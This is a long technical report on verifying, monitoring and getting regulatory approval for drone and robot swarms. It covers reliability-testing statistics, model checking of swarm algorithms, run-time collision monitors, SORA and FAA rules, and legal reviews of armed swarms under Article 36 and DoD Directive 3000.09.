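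A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand processors could get through 30 million hours in 30 hours. But the bound would then apply only to the simulated swarm. If the simulator left out camera glare, for example, glare could still cause the real swarm to enter an occupied sector on one evening in ten.

The formula also assumes that each hour is an independent test under the same conditions as later use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that there is often some reason to doubt independence. Three hundred hours flown at midday provide no evidence about how the swarm behaves when the sun is low, and many hours flown in the same week share the same weather.

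Testers need fewer hours if they already have good reason to trust the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that combines earlier confidence with test results and can reduce testing to a feasible amount. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a swarm has no serious fault, and any such fault would cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours without a failure, they can be 99.4 per cent sure. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in ten million hours, they are still only 90 per cent sure after the same test. The method therefore relies heavily on the initial 90 per cent, which has to come from analysing the design. In the valley, checking each drone's program separately would have made the engineers too confident in the group.

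Aviation also spreads testing over time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before approval might number about a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. According to the paper, the approving authority initially needs enough confidence only for a small fleet over, say, six months. Six months without a failure then helps justify another six with more aircraft. Operators could introduce swarms in the same way, as long as they did not change the design, including the number of drones in each swarm.

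### Why a pass with ten drones says little about eleven

Adding one drone can make a stable swarm unstable. Suppose the drones are trying to settle on their average height. Each hears all the others and corrects its height at a rate of one per second for each neighbour. Olfati-Saber's formula then gives a maximum delay of $\pi/(2N)$ seconds for $N$ drones, which is 0.157 seconds for ten and 0.143 for eleven. If messages arrive 0.15 seconds late, ten drones settle on a common height, while eleven swing up and down by increasing amounts.

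In the valley, an eleventh drone could add another false "clear" to the count. If each camera misses an aircraft 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the extra drone doubles the chance of a mistaken crossing, from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 3,400. Raising the quorum to seven would reduce that chance to about 1 in 44,000, but the swarm would still stall if five cameras failed.

Even a limit written as a percentage can have a different effect when the number of robots changes. The cloakroom rule requires that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots be stationary. In a swarm of ten, no robot may stand still, but in a swarm of eleven one may, and the swarm still meets the limit if that robot stops in front of the fire exit.

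Testing a swarm at several sizes helps, especially in simulation, where adding a drone takes little effort. The GPS fuzzers, for instance, succeeded more often against larger swarms. But tests with 10, 20 and 40 drones could miss a problem that appears only with 11 or 30. Covering every size at once requires a mathematical proof.

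## What limits on a swarm's behaviour can be guaranteed?

Besides testing a swarm, engineers can use a mathematical model of it to prove properties of the local rule before take-off. Such a proof can cover every swarm size at once, but it applies only to the simplified swarm in the model. Engineers can also load a run-time monitor onto each drone. This is a simple, separately checked program that overrides the main software when the drone is about to break a safety limit. It works on real drones, but it can enforce only limits that a drone can check from its own readings and its neighbours' messages.

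### Checking every run of a model

A model checker starts from a description of each robot as a set of states and permitted moves. It checks every sequence of moves the robots could make against a requirement, whereas a simulation covers only the runs that somebody starts. If a sequence breaks the requirement, the model checker returns it as a counterexample.

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping wheeled robots together. A robot drives straight ahead until it has fewer neighbours than a set number, then turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns left or right at random. The researchers put the robots on a small grid whose edges join up, so a robot leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. They checked whether a robot that lost contact with the others would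 always regain it.

Two robots met this requirement if they moved simultaneously but not if they took turns, and three robots failed in both cases. In one counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while the third drives south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows the others north for ever, always at the same distance because all three travel at the same speed. The pair never turn back because each still has one neighbour, which is all the rule requires. Roboticists already knew of this flaw, but the program found it without any hint of where to look.

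The two-robot checks took at most two minutes, while some of the three-robot checks took more than an hour. The number of states grows very quickly with the number of robots. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) counted 423 states for one robot following the alpha algorithm and 177,243 for three. With seven robots, their program ran out of time.

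### Finding an emergence threshold

Checking one size after another would never cover every size, and no general method can determine, for every swarm design, whether it is safe at all sizes. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this in 1986. Suppose that each robot added to a swarm lets it carry out one more step of some computer program, and that the swarm misbehaves if and only if the program finishes. The swarm is then safe at every size only if the program never finishes. A general method for checking swarms could therefore decide whether each program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do for every program.

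Researchers avoid this problem by restricting what the robots can do. In a second 2015 paper, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio consider robots that react to which actions their neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them. For such robots, the researchers can always determine whether a property has an emergence threshold, a swarm size at and above which the property provably holds.

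In the valley example, the threshold is six drones. Because the quorum is fixed at six, blinded cameras can send the group into an occupied sector in any swarm of six or more, but not in a smaller one. This threshold is easy to see because the rule is short. For less obvious cases, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method begins with a single model that covers every swarm size. If the property concerns two robots, the model follows those two individually and replaces all the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. The list doesn't record how many robots share a state, so it stays finite however large the swarm becomes.

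Runs of this model can still go on forever, so the method cuts off each run after it has repeated the same cycle a few times. The number of repetitions depends on how many statements about time are nested in the property. "Eventually always connected" has two, and a property with so few is either true of both a run that repeats a cycle ten times and one that repeats it a hundred times, or false of both.

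The last step is to count how many robots each remaining run needs. If robots in one state move to two different states, there must be at least two of them. If the robots in one of those new states then split again, the run needs a third. The largest total over all the runs, plus the two robots followed individually, is the candidate threshold. Every swarm of at least this size can perform every run that matters, so either they all have the property or none of them does. Running an ordinary model checker on one swarm of exactly that size shows which is the case.

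Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to the beta algorithm, another rule for gathering robots. A robot turns back if it loses a neighbour that too few of its remaining neighbours can still detect. It turns left or right at random when it gains a neighbour, and otherwise drives on. The required property was that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to all the others, directly or through other robots, and stay connected. On a five-by-five grid, with a sensing range of one square, the method gave a threshold of 16.

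The property fails with 16 robots, and therefore with any larger number. This means that in at least one possible run the robots never form a lasting cluster, though they may form one in other runs. Swarms of fewer than 16 would need separate checks.

The example may also reveal little about the beta algorithm as roboticists use it. A robot that loses a neighbour turns back if the number of its remaining neighbours that can still detect the lost one is below a limit. The paper sets this limit to zero, which, taken literally, disables the rule because a count cannot be below zero.

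The method in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's other 2015 paper can also determine whether a property holds for swarms of every size, although for some rules its search never ends. The search did end for the alpha algorithm, confirming that the flaw Dixon and colleagues had found with three robots is present in every larger swarm.

### Random choices, faulty robots and neural networks

Many swarm rules involve chance, so a designer may want to know how many robots are needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extends the threshold method to such questions. The paper's example is a group of robots that must visit every square of a grid. Each robot moves to the neighbouring square with the fewest recorded visits and chooses at random if there is a tie.

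On a grid of three squares by three, with joined edges, a robot has eight equally likely routes for its first two moves. If at least one robot takes each route, the group visits every square. The chance that $M$ robots all miss a particular route is $(7/8)^M$, so the chance that they miss at least one of the eight is no more than

$$8\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{M}$$

This comes to about 5 per cent for 38 robots, the threshold that the researchers' program reported for 95 per cent. For 99 per cent it reported 51. Fewer robots would often be enough, because two routes lead to each of the four squares furthest from the start. On a five-by-five grid, the threshold for 95 per cent was 145 robots, and on a ten-by-ten grid the program ran out of time. The method is not yet practical, since few operators would send 38 drones to search nine squares.

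A designer may also want to know how many faulty members a swarm can tolerate. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano added a second type of robot that can misbehave and searched for the smallest faulty share that breaks a property. They found a share of 33 per cent for the alpha algorithm, with different starting conditions from those in the earlier studies, and 50 per cent for robots carrying an object together, some of which may pull the wrong way.

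These percentages are imprecise estimates of the faulty share at which the property fails. The result for the alpha algorithm could be too high by up to 25 percentage points, so the proof covers only swarms in which fewer than about 8 per cent of the robots are faulty. For the carrying robots the margin is 50 points, so the proof does not show that any faulty share is safe. A finer search would narrow these margins but take longer. In the valley, seven of the ten cameras failed together, and a proof that the swarm can tolerate a third of its drones failing would not have covered that.

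The newest extension deals with learned policies. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell studied a game in which a colony needs guards. Guarding costs an agent two points of health and resting restores one, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. A neural network with two layers of four units decides whether an agent is willing to guard. They found that two agents can survive for three, four or five steps only if the colony has at least three agents.

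That result shows what can happen in some runs, but a safety guarantee has to cover every possible run. When the researchers checked whether the agents would survive in every run, they found that this failed after a single step, because even willing agents may all choose to rest. The network is also tiny. Even the modest drone network described earlier, with two layers of 64 units, has 16 times as many units.

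### What the models leave out

The robots in these proofs usually move between the squares of a small grid. They have no size, so any number can share a square, and the grid does not grow with the swarm. A result for "every larger swarm" on the five-by-five grid therefore covers a thousand robots on 25 squares. That crowding would be the main danger for aircraft, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method cannot deal with collision avoidance.

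The robots are also usually assumed to move in synchronised steps. This assumption can determine the result, as it did for Dixon and colleagues' two robots. They thought simultaneous movement better matched the real robots, which move at nearly the same speed and check for neighbours often. But drones whose messages arrive up to a second late might not fit either version of the model.

The robots are also normally identical, though several of the methods could handle more than one type. A model of the valley swarm would need at least two types, one for each camera, and some way of counting reports. Under the restriction in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's threshold method, a drone could tell that "clear" had been broadcast, but not whether by one drone or six.

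These simplifications make a failed check more useful than a pass. A failed check produces a counterexample, a specific sequence of moves that an engineer can try in a detailed simulator or on real robots. If the sequence cannot happen there, the engineer corrects the model. A pass gives the engineer no such sequence to try, and the real swarm may still fail because of something the model leaves out.

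### Slowing down before a boundary

A control barrier function is a common basis for a monitor that works in flight. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive while the drone is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to a boundary. The monitor then allows $h$ to shrink only in proportion to its current value:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

A drone flying straight at the boundary can therefore fly no faster than $\alpha$ times the remaining distance. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 m/s when 20 metres away and up to 2 m/s when 4 metres away. If the main software commands a higher speed, the monitor substitutes the closest permitted command. The drone can keep approaching the boundary but never crosses it. To keep two drones at least a distance $D$ apart, the engineer can use $h = \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 - D^2$ and have each drone make half of any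 correction.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can physically do what the monitor requires. If the engineer sets $\alpha$ to 1 per second, the monitor lets the drone fly at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the boundary. A drone that can brake at 4 m/s² at most needs 12.5 metres to stop from that speed, so it crosses the boundary. Engineers avoid this by including the braking distance in $h$.

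### Eight drones ordered to one point

To apply such a limit in their outdoor trial, Phillips and colleagues used a monitor on each of the eight quadcopters. Twice a second, the monitor calculated the drone's reachable set, a box around all the positions the drone could occupy within four seconds, allowing for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 m/s in velocity.

For example, a drone that measures its speed as 5 m/s could be flying at 6.5 m/s. In four seconds it could travel 26 metres, and the position error adds 1.5 metres, so its box extends 27.5 metres ahead. If two such drones are flying straight at each other, their boxes meet when they are 55 metres apart, which is 5.5 seconds before they would collide at their measured speeds.

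The drone's computer starts with a rough, oversized box, then tightens it by dividing the four seconds into shorter and shorter steps until its allotted five milliseconds run out. In the first round of flights, this took up to 16 milliseconds because the program began another calculation whenever any time was left. The researchers then had it estimate whether each calculation would fit before starting it, and the longest time fell to 5.3 milliseconds.

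Each drone broadcasts its box and compares it with those it receives, ignoring any that have expired. If two boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear. A complete check takes about half a second, most of which is radio delay.

For the test, the drones flew a slow tracking mission over an area slightly larger than a football pitch. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, as a faulty swarm controller might. The drones detected the danger and stopped. Phillips and colleagues report that the monitors detected all 140 deliberate attempts to cause a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. They also give 140 as the total number of individual drone flights, so it is unclear how often all eight drones converged. If the attempts were independent, 140 successes without a failure give 95 per cent confidence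 that the monitor fails in fewer than about 2 per cent of such attempts.

On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. If every message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent. To fit five messages into the look-ahead time $T$ with a radio delay of $\tau_b$, a drone must send one at least every

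$$T_v = \frac{T-\tau_b}{4}$$

seconds. The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it. That looks like a slip, since it would let drones with slower radios send messages less often. With a delay of half a second, the correct limit is 0.875 seconds, so the half-second interval in the trial was short enough.

But the slowest message in the second round of flights took 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three could arrive in time, and the chance of losing all three would be about 6 per cent. Messages may also be lost for the same reason. If a drone's transmitter fails, its neighbours receive none of its boxes.

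The monitor also makes drones keep far apart, because it compares everywhere that each drone could be during the four seconds, rather than where they could be at the same moment. If one drone flies 20 metres behind another, both at 5 m/s, their boxes overlap and both brake, although the follower is not catching up. The 30 Budapest quadcopters came within 5 to 15 metres of one another, so they could hardly have flown as a flock with these settings.

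### How many drones can check one another?

In each cycle, a drone has to calculate and encode its own box, then decode and check one box from every other drone. Phillips and colleagues use this to work out the largest number of drones that the onboard computer could handle:

$$N \le \frac{T_v-\tau_{rs}-\tau_e}{\tau_d+\tau_c}+1$$

Here $T_v$ is the length of the cycle, 500 milliseconds. In the first round of flights, the longest times were 16 milliseconds to calculate a box ($\tau_{rs}$), 0.016 to encode it ($\tau_e$), 0.13 to decode one from another drone ($\tau_d$) and 0.012 to check it for overlap ($\tau_c$). This gives

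$$N \le \frac{500-16-0.016}{0.13+0.012}+1 \approx 3{,}409$$

The paper gives a maximum of 3,968 drones, which does not match its own table of times. A check for overlap took up to 0.71 milliseconds in the second round, and with that time the same formula allows only about 633 drones.

The radios would set a much lower limit. The eight drones together sent 16 messages a second and lost about 40 per cent of them. A swarm of 633 would send 1,266 a second. Each drone in the trial transmitted whenever it was ready, so more messages would collide in a larger swarm. Phillips and colleagues expect this to make the system unsafe long before the computers are overloaded.

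One proposal is to give each drone its own time slot. This would prevent messages from colliding, but it would limit how many drones could transmit in each cycle. If each message took five milliseconds to send, for example, a half-second cycle would have room for 100 drones.

### Separation for any number of drones

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, proved that under certain conditions drones can stay apart in a swarm of any size. The proof concerns simulated drones that arrange themselves into a picture without a central plan. At each step, a drone finds the line halfway between itself and each nearby drone. It then chooses a next position on its own side of every line and at least $r_s$ from each line. Here $r_s$ is the drone's radius $r_d$ plus $\varepsilon$, the furthest a disturbance could push the drone in one step.

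Two neighbours therefore aim for positions at least $2r_s$ apart. Even if disturbances push them straight towards each other, the distance between their centres is still at least

$$2r_s - 2\varepsilon = 2r_d$$

so they can touch but not overlap. With a radius of 0.3 metres and disturbances of up to 0.1, each drone stays 0.4 metres from the line. The drones aim to be at least 0.8 metres apart and end up at least 0.6 metres apart, which is exactly two radii. Drones outside sensing range are too far away to collide within one step. If the drones start apart, they therefore stay apart at every step.

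This argument holds for any number of drones. A collision needs only two, so it is enough to prove that any two stay apart, and drones can join or drop out without affecting the proof. But whether a swarm stays together depends on all its members, so proofs about gathering need a threshold.

The simulated drones fly in a flat plane and can stop or turn instantly. The proof also assumes that they sense their neighbours' positions exactly. Horaira notes that an engineer could add a known sensing error to $\varepsilon$, which would widen the gaps. An error larger than the allowance would break the guarantee. Suppose two drones each sense the other as one metre too far away. Each then places the halfway line half a metre too far towards the other, so they may come a metre closer than planned, which is more than the whole gap in the example above.

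The proof also requires every drone to be able to move to a position that satisfies all the limits. In a dense crowd, disturbances can push drones so close together that one of them has no such position. That drone then makes the least bad move available, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In one experiment without the spacing rule, drones collided in all 720 runs. With the rule, Horaira's controller produced overlaps in 5 of 21,088 runs, all by less than 1 per cent of a drone's diameter. Four of those runs involved traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and in the fifth the disturbances were four times as strong as usual. The theorem covers swarms of every size, but larger ones seem more likely to get into a jam where it no longer applies.

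The way drones divide up their work can cause jams too. Horaira also tested a method in which a drone's claim to a place in the picture never expired, even after the drone was destroyed. Drones waiting for blocked places crowded together, and they overlapped in 46 of 4,262 runs, by up to 17 per cent of their diameter. The spacing rule was the same, so a developer who changes only how drones choose tasks still needs to check that they stay apart.

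### What these limits would have done in the valley

Limits on speed and location are easier to guarantee than limits on spacing, because each drone can obey them on its own. If no drone flies faster than 10 m/s, the swarm does not either. But these guarantees depend on accurate measurements. A monitor that relies on GPS cannot stop a swarm from crossing a boundary if interference shifts every measured position by 30 metres.

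Working monitors for speed, boundaries and spacing would not have prevented the collision in the valley. The ten drones would have crossed into the next sector below the speed limit, inside the search area and well clear of one another, and one of them would still have hit the helicopter. The swarm had wrongly determined that the sector was clear, and none of these monitors would have checked that.

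A monitor for that mistake would have to check whether the sector really was clear, which would require a sensor that works when the cameras do not. If the drones had such a sensor, the designer could have used it in the main rule. With Horaira's controller, drones may be wrong about which places are free, but a separate spacing rule keeps such mistakes from causing collisions. This works because a drone can sense the other drones directly, whereas the valley drones could detect the helicopter only with their cameras.

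An engineer could still have proved that the swarm stays out of an occupied sector as long as no more than five cameras miss the aircraft. The proof would not have helped, because seven cameras missed the helicopter. Any guarantee about a group's judgement depends on a similar assumption about how many members can be wrong at once, and a weakness they share can easily make that assumption false.

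The designer could have made the assumption weaker by raising the quorum to ten. The swarm would then have stayed out if at least one camera detected the helicopter, and three did. But a single broken camera would have stopped the search, and even with all ten working, the search would have been much slower. If each camera fails to recognise a clear sector one time in ten, independently of the others, all ten report "clear" on only 35 per cent of attempts.

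Designers can sometimes replace the judgement with a limit that a monitor can check. If the helicopter had broadcast its position, the drones could have treated it as a neighbour and avoided it without using their cameras. But braking might not have been enough. In Phillips and colleagues' trial, all the aircraft on a collision course stopped, whereas a helicopter flying at 40 m/s covers 160 metres in four seconds and could hit a hovering drone. The drones would have needed a rule for getting out of its way.

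The operator could also have kept each sector closed with a virtual boundary until someone confirmed by radio that no aircraft was inside. A wrong count could not then have sent the drones across the boundary, but the helicopter's safety would have depended on that person being right.

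## What does it take to get a swarm approved?

Before the ten drones took off in the valley, an official read a file about them and approved the flight. In Europe, the file for a civilian swarm would probably follow a scoring method called SORA. Government lawyers and senior defence officials would review the file for an armed swarm. Nobody designed either procedure for aircraft that make decisions together, so much depends on what the reviewer thinks to ask.

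### Scoring the risk of a flight

SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, comes from JARUS, a body in which national aviation authorities draft common rules for drones. It covers flights that are too risky for Europe's lightly regulated "open" category but not risky enough to need certification like an airliner's. The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people beneath it, then an air risk class, from a to d, for the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions such as a parachute or restricted flying hours can lower these classes.

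Together the two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. With a ground class of 3, air class b leads to SAIL II and air class c to SAIL IV. If the authority thought helicopters were common enough in the valley to raise the air risk by one class, the operator would go up two levels. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet safety objectives on matters such as design, maintenance and crew training. At low assurance the operator's own declaration is often enough, while at high assurance an independent body checks the evidence.

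SORA also requires some means of avoiding other aircraft, which in air class c should cut the risk of collision to about a third. If glare sends a valley swarm into one in ten occupied sectors, the swarm appears to meet this requirement comfortably. An authority would examine more than this ratio, which is an average and doesn't show that when the swarm fails, ten aircraft fly into the sector together.

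For equipment failures, engineers can borrow targets from civil aviation, which become stricter as the consequences get worse. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, apply them to a search-and-rescue swarm:

| Hazard | Severity | Target per flight hour | One event in (continuous flight) |
|---|---|---|---|
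| Several drones collide or hit the ground | Catastrophic | below $10^{-9}$ | 114,000 years |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | below $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 years |
| The command link fails | Major | below $10^{-5}$ | 11 years |
| The swarm fails to detect the missing person | Minor | below $10^{-3}$ | 6 weeks |

Aviation engineers also give each function a design assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which sets how rigorously developers must specify, review and test it. The level is not a measured failure rate.

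Giacomossi and colleagues assume that their mission is at SAIL IV, where SORA calls for recognised airworthiness standards, so they adopt the $10^{-7}$ target. British guidance accepts 30,000 failure-free hours at SAIL IV, which can support only a limit about a thousand times looser. The two figures may not cover exactly the same failures, but the gap is large enough that one can infer little from SAIL IV approval about how often a drone will crash.

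A target per aircraft also allows more crashes in a bigger swarm. If each drone just meets a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, a swarm of ten loses a drone about every million hours, and a swarm of 100 loses one about every 100,000 hours.

### One person, several drones

In the United States, Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for drones under 55 pounds, forbids a person from piloting more than one at a time. The FAA can waive this ban if an applicant shows that the flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions, and light-show companies rely on these waivers. The valley operator would need a waiver to fly ten drones and probably another to fly them out of sight. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists an improved waiver process that uses AI.

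The proposed Part 108 would let qualified operators fly beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver for each case (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. An executive order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The FAA missed it. On 3 December, Ryan reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December (*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

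As proposed, Part 108 puts duties on the operator, including training programmes, record-keeping and cybersecurity. It also caps fleets under a permit at 100 active drones for parcel delivery and 25 for surveying, but these caps do not limit what the drones may do together.

One proposed change would, under certain conditions, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a Part 108 drone. Ryan lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A rescue helicopter in a remote valley might not fall under any of them. If it had no transmitter, its pilot could be required to avoid ten small aircraft that are very hard to see. The FAA reopened comments on this provision in January, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed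 aircraft.

European law has no equivalent blanket ban, but the ready-made risk assessments that the European regulator publishes for common operations generally allow each pilot only one aircraft at a time. A swarm operator therefore usually has to prepare a full SORA assessment and apply to the national authority.

None of these rules appears to set a general requirement on the group rather than on each aircraft. For example, no rule limits how often ten drones may wrongly agree that a sector is empty. An American waiver or a European authorisation can include conditions on the group, such as a minimum spacing, but these conditions bind only the operator who applied.

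### A monitor around unverified software

Giacomossi and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, propose a way to certify a swarm without a central controller that doesn't require verifying the planner, the software that coordinates the drones. Predictable software is easier to certify, and swarm planners are often unpredictable. The researchers would therefore surround the planner on each drone with more trustworthy equipment.

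The planner runs on a mission computer and needs only level D assurance. Two redundant flight computers, at level C, keep the drone in the air. A safety monitor, at level B, can override the planner. The monitor has its own hardware and its own cable, so a flood of messages on the main data lines cannot block its commands.

The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communications as nominal, degraded or failed, and applies three fixed rules:

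- If a motor's speed differs too much from the commanded speed, or the battery runs low, the monitor limits how fast the drone may fly.
- If satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, it makes the drone land.
- If regular signals from the swarm stop, or the radio signal becomes too weak, it sends the drone back to base.

The other drones receive these ratings and take them into account when they share out work. Drone $i$ calculates the cost of doing task $j$ as

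$$J_{ij} = w_d\,\lVert p_i - p_{\text{task}_j}\rVert + P(H_i, \text{task}_j)$$

The first term is the distance to the task multiplied by a weight, and $P$ is a penalty that depends on the drone's health ratings $H_i$. The penalty is zero for a healthy drone. For a degraded one, it is infinite for tasks that need agility, so the drone never wins them, but only moderate for hovering as a radio relay.

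In the paper's worked scenario, a motor on drone D loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor detects this within 50 milliseconds and restricts the drone within 100 milliseconds. Its neighbours receive the warning within 200 milliseconds. They have divided up its search area by 500 milliseconds, and drone D becomes a relay.

The 100-millisecond limit comes from how fast a drone tips over. Giacomossi and colleagues treat a tilt of 30 degrees (0.524 radians) as the most it can recover from. Their example has a thrust imbalance of up to 60 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm and a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², which gives an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared. The time available is then

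$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.524}{120}} \approx 0.093 \text{ seconds}$$

They give a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and conclude that 100 is fast enough, but with their own example values, 100 milliseconds is slightly too slow.

### Where the 99.91 per cent comes from

The reliability calculation covers one drone crashing out of control:

$$\lambda_{\text{haz}} \approx \lambda_{FC}(1-C) + \lambda_{m}$$

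Here $\lambda_{FC}$ is the rate of dangerous flight-computer faults, which Giacomossi and colleagues estimate at $10^{-4}$ per hour. The monitor catches a share $C$ of them. Its own hardware fails undetected at a rate $\lambda_m$ of $10^{-8}$ per hour. To meet the target,

$$10^{-4}(1-C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-C < \frac{9\times10^{-8}}{10^{-4}} = 0.0009$$

so $C$ must exceed 0.9991, and the monitor may miss at most nine critical faults in 10,000. If the flight computer were ten times less reliable, the monitor would have to catch 99.991 per cent. With one ten times more reliable, 99.1 per cent would do.

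Giacomossi and colleagues argue from a design and did not build hardware or fly drones. The first fault rate is an estimate, and the second is a requirement that a builder would still have to meet. The extra equipment also limits the design to drones heavier than about 10 kilograms, which excludes drones as small as the 290-gram Perdix.

Still, the argument replaces a target that would take some 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate with one that engineers could test. They could show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches 99.91 per cent of faults by deliberately causing about 3,300 faults and checking that it catches every one. It is difficult, however, to choose faults that resemble those that occur in flight.

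The calculation leaves out drones that suffer a second failure on the way home. Giacomossi and colleagues estimate the chance of this at up to $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for a ten-minute return and call that "below the Hazardous threshold", although it is 170 times as large as the threshold. They are comparing a chance per return with a rate per hour. If drones have to return once in 10,000 hours, second failures add at most $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour and the conclusion still holds. But if drones have to return once in 100 hours because of worn motors and weak radios, second failures could add $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is more than the whole target.

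Shared faults are a bigger worry. Each of the two flight-computer channels fails at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and the design relies on both failing together at only $10^{-8}$, the product of the two rates. If one channel failure in a thousand came from something that affected both, such as a software bug, those failures alone would use up the entire $10^{-7}$. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem between the monitor and the mission computer, which might share a power supply.

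The fault tree for collisions between drones, where the target is $10^{-9}$ per hour, contains no numbers. In it, a collision happens only if the drones are on a collision course and both cooperative planning and last-moment avoidance fail. But the software for both layers of protection runs on the same mission computer, so one fault could disable both. The monitor is supposed to catch any dangerous path that results. If it misses 0.09 per cent of these, meeting the target requires the planner to produce no more than about one every 900,000 hours, which is a lot to expect of level D software. None of the monitor's three rules compares a drone's path with the positions of the other drones.

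In the valley, all ten monitors would have rated their drones as nominal, because the motors, batteries, radios and satellite positions were fine and the ratings don't cover the camera.

### Approving an armed swarm

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not set a procedure, and states need not publish the results. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the United States has not joined the protocol but has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

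A reviewer has to ask whether forces can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that passes this test alone could fail it in a group. In the Swarm Forge trials, drones proposed attacking white civilian pickups. When reviewing a single drone, a reviewer would ask how often its software makes that mistake. For the swarm, the reviewer would also have to ask whether one drone's mistake can spread to the others, how many must agree before the group attacks, and whether the drones stay in their assigned area when messages are lost. The phrase "means or method of warfare" gives a reviewer good grounds to examine the swarm even if every drone has passed.

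The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, adds a separate review. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

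The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as those in a surveillance swarm. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected still need testing and a legal review, but they are exempt from the senior review. Auterion's five drones, whose operator picked every aim point on the tank, would probably be exempt. A much larger swarm that divided an operator's chosen targets among its members would probably be exempt too, though its group behaviour might be far harder to predict.

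The directive comes closest of these rules to setting a requirement for the group. It requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input. A reviewer could apply this limit to the whole swarm. But the directive does not mention swarms, set a number for acceptable group failures or explain how to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

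The text may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions. A US defence bill would turn some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

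### When the swarm changes after approval

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The number of drones is not on this list. An armed force could go from ten drones to forty with the same software and reasonably conclude that it needs no new review, unless the first approval specified the size of the swarm.

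The list includes changes of algorithm, but only substantial ones. Suppose ten armed drones attack once six of them identify a vehicle as hostile, and each drone mistakes a harmless vehicle for a hostile one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Lowering the quorum from six to five changes a single digit in the program but raises the chance of a mistaken attack from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 610. An official who judged the change by the amount of code would not count it as substantial.

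Testing rules may catch what the senior review misses. Changes made after initial operational testing must go through further checks, and the Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests for each new "operating state", a description of the system's status. The number of states to test therefore depends on whether the system is a single drone or the whole swarm. If each drone has five operating states, a swarm of ten has $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations, and an eleventh drone raises this to about 49 million. If each drone counts as a separate system, there are only five states to test however large the swarm is, and nobody has to examine the combinations.

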